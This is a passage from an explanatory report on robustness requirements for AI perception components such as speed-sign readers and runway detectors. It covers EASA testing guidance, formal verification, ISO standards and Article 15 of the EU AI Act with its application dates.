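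EASA also expects the tests to cover all pairs of operating parameters. Suppose a classifier has to read signs for seven speed limits at three levels each of haze, light and blur. Of the 189 possible combinations, 21 well-chosen ones include every pair of values at least once, which makes combined tests practical. These tests can still miss a failure that occurs only when haze, poor light and blur coincide, so an engineer might add the three-way combinations that are common at the site.

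The ForMuLA report is more encouraging about proofs, but it does not recommend particular tools. EASA presents it as showing that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The demonstration used a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, a much smaller problem than classifying camera images, and the summary lists scalability as a limitation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that regulators still had no guidelines on which tools and methods to use for the relevant objectives.

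The guidance for aviation is on its way to becoming regulation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists a proposed Issue 03 of the guidance, dated 3 June 2026, and a formal proposal for detailed AI specifications, dated 10 November 2025. EASA drafted the formal proposal in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that, according to EASA, a second proposal will connect the specifications with existing aviation rules. The EU has not yet adopted these proposals.

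The ISO documents are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them compulsory. Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness. Part 2, a standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to prove robustness, including how to state the property and the range of inputs, but does not require manufacturers to use them. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full standard is ready. Manufacturers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, verify them and present an assurance argument, so a safety case built with AMLAS would supply much of what they need.

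Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets binding but general requirements for high-risk systems. They must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. Setting minimums before comparing models fits well with this requirement.

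The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the duties for high-risk systems apply later. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July had moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in road traffic management, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

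This timetable largely does not apply to a sign reader in a car or a runway detector in an aircraft. The act applies Article 15 to vehicles and aircraft only indirectly, by obliging the EU to take its requirements into account when writing the rules for those sectors. The manufacturer of a roadside camera that controls traffic may have to comply with Article 15 from December 2027, while the maker of a car with the same classifier has to follow the vehicle approval rules.
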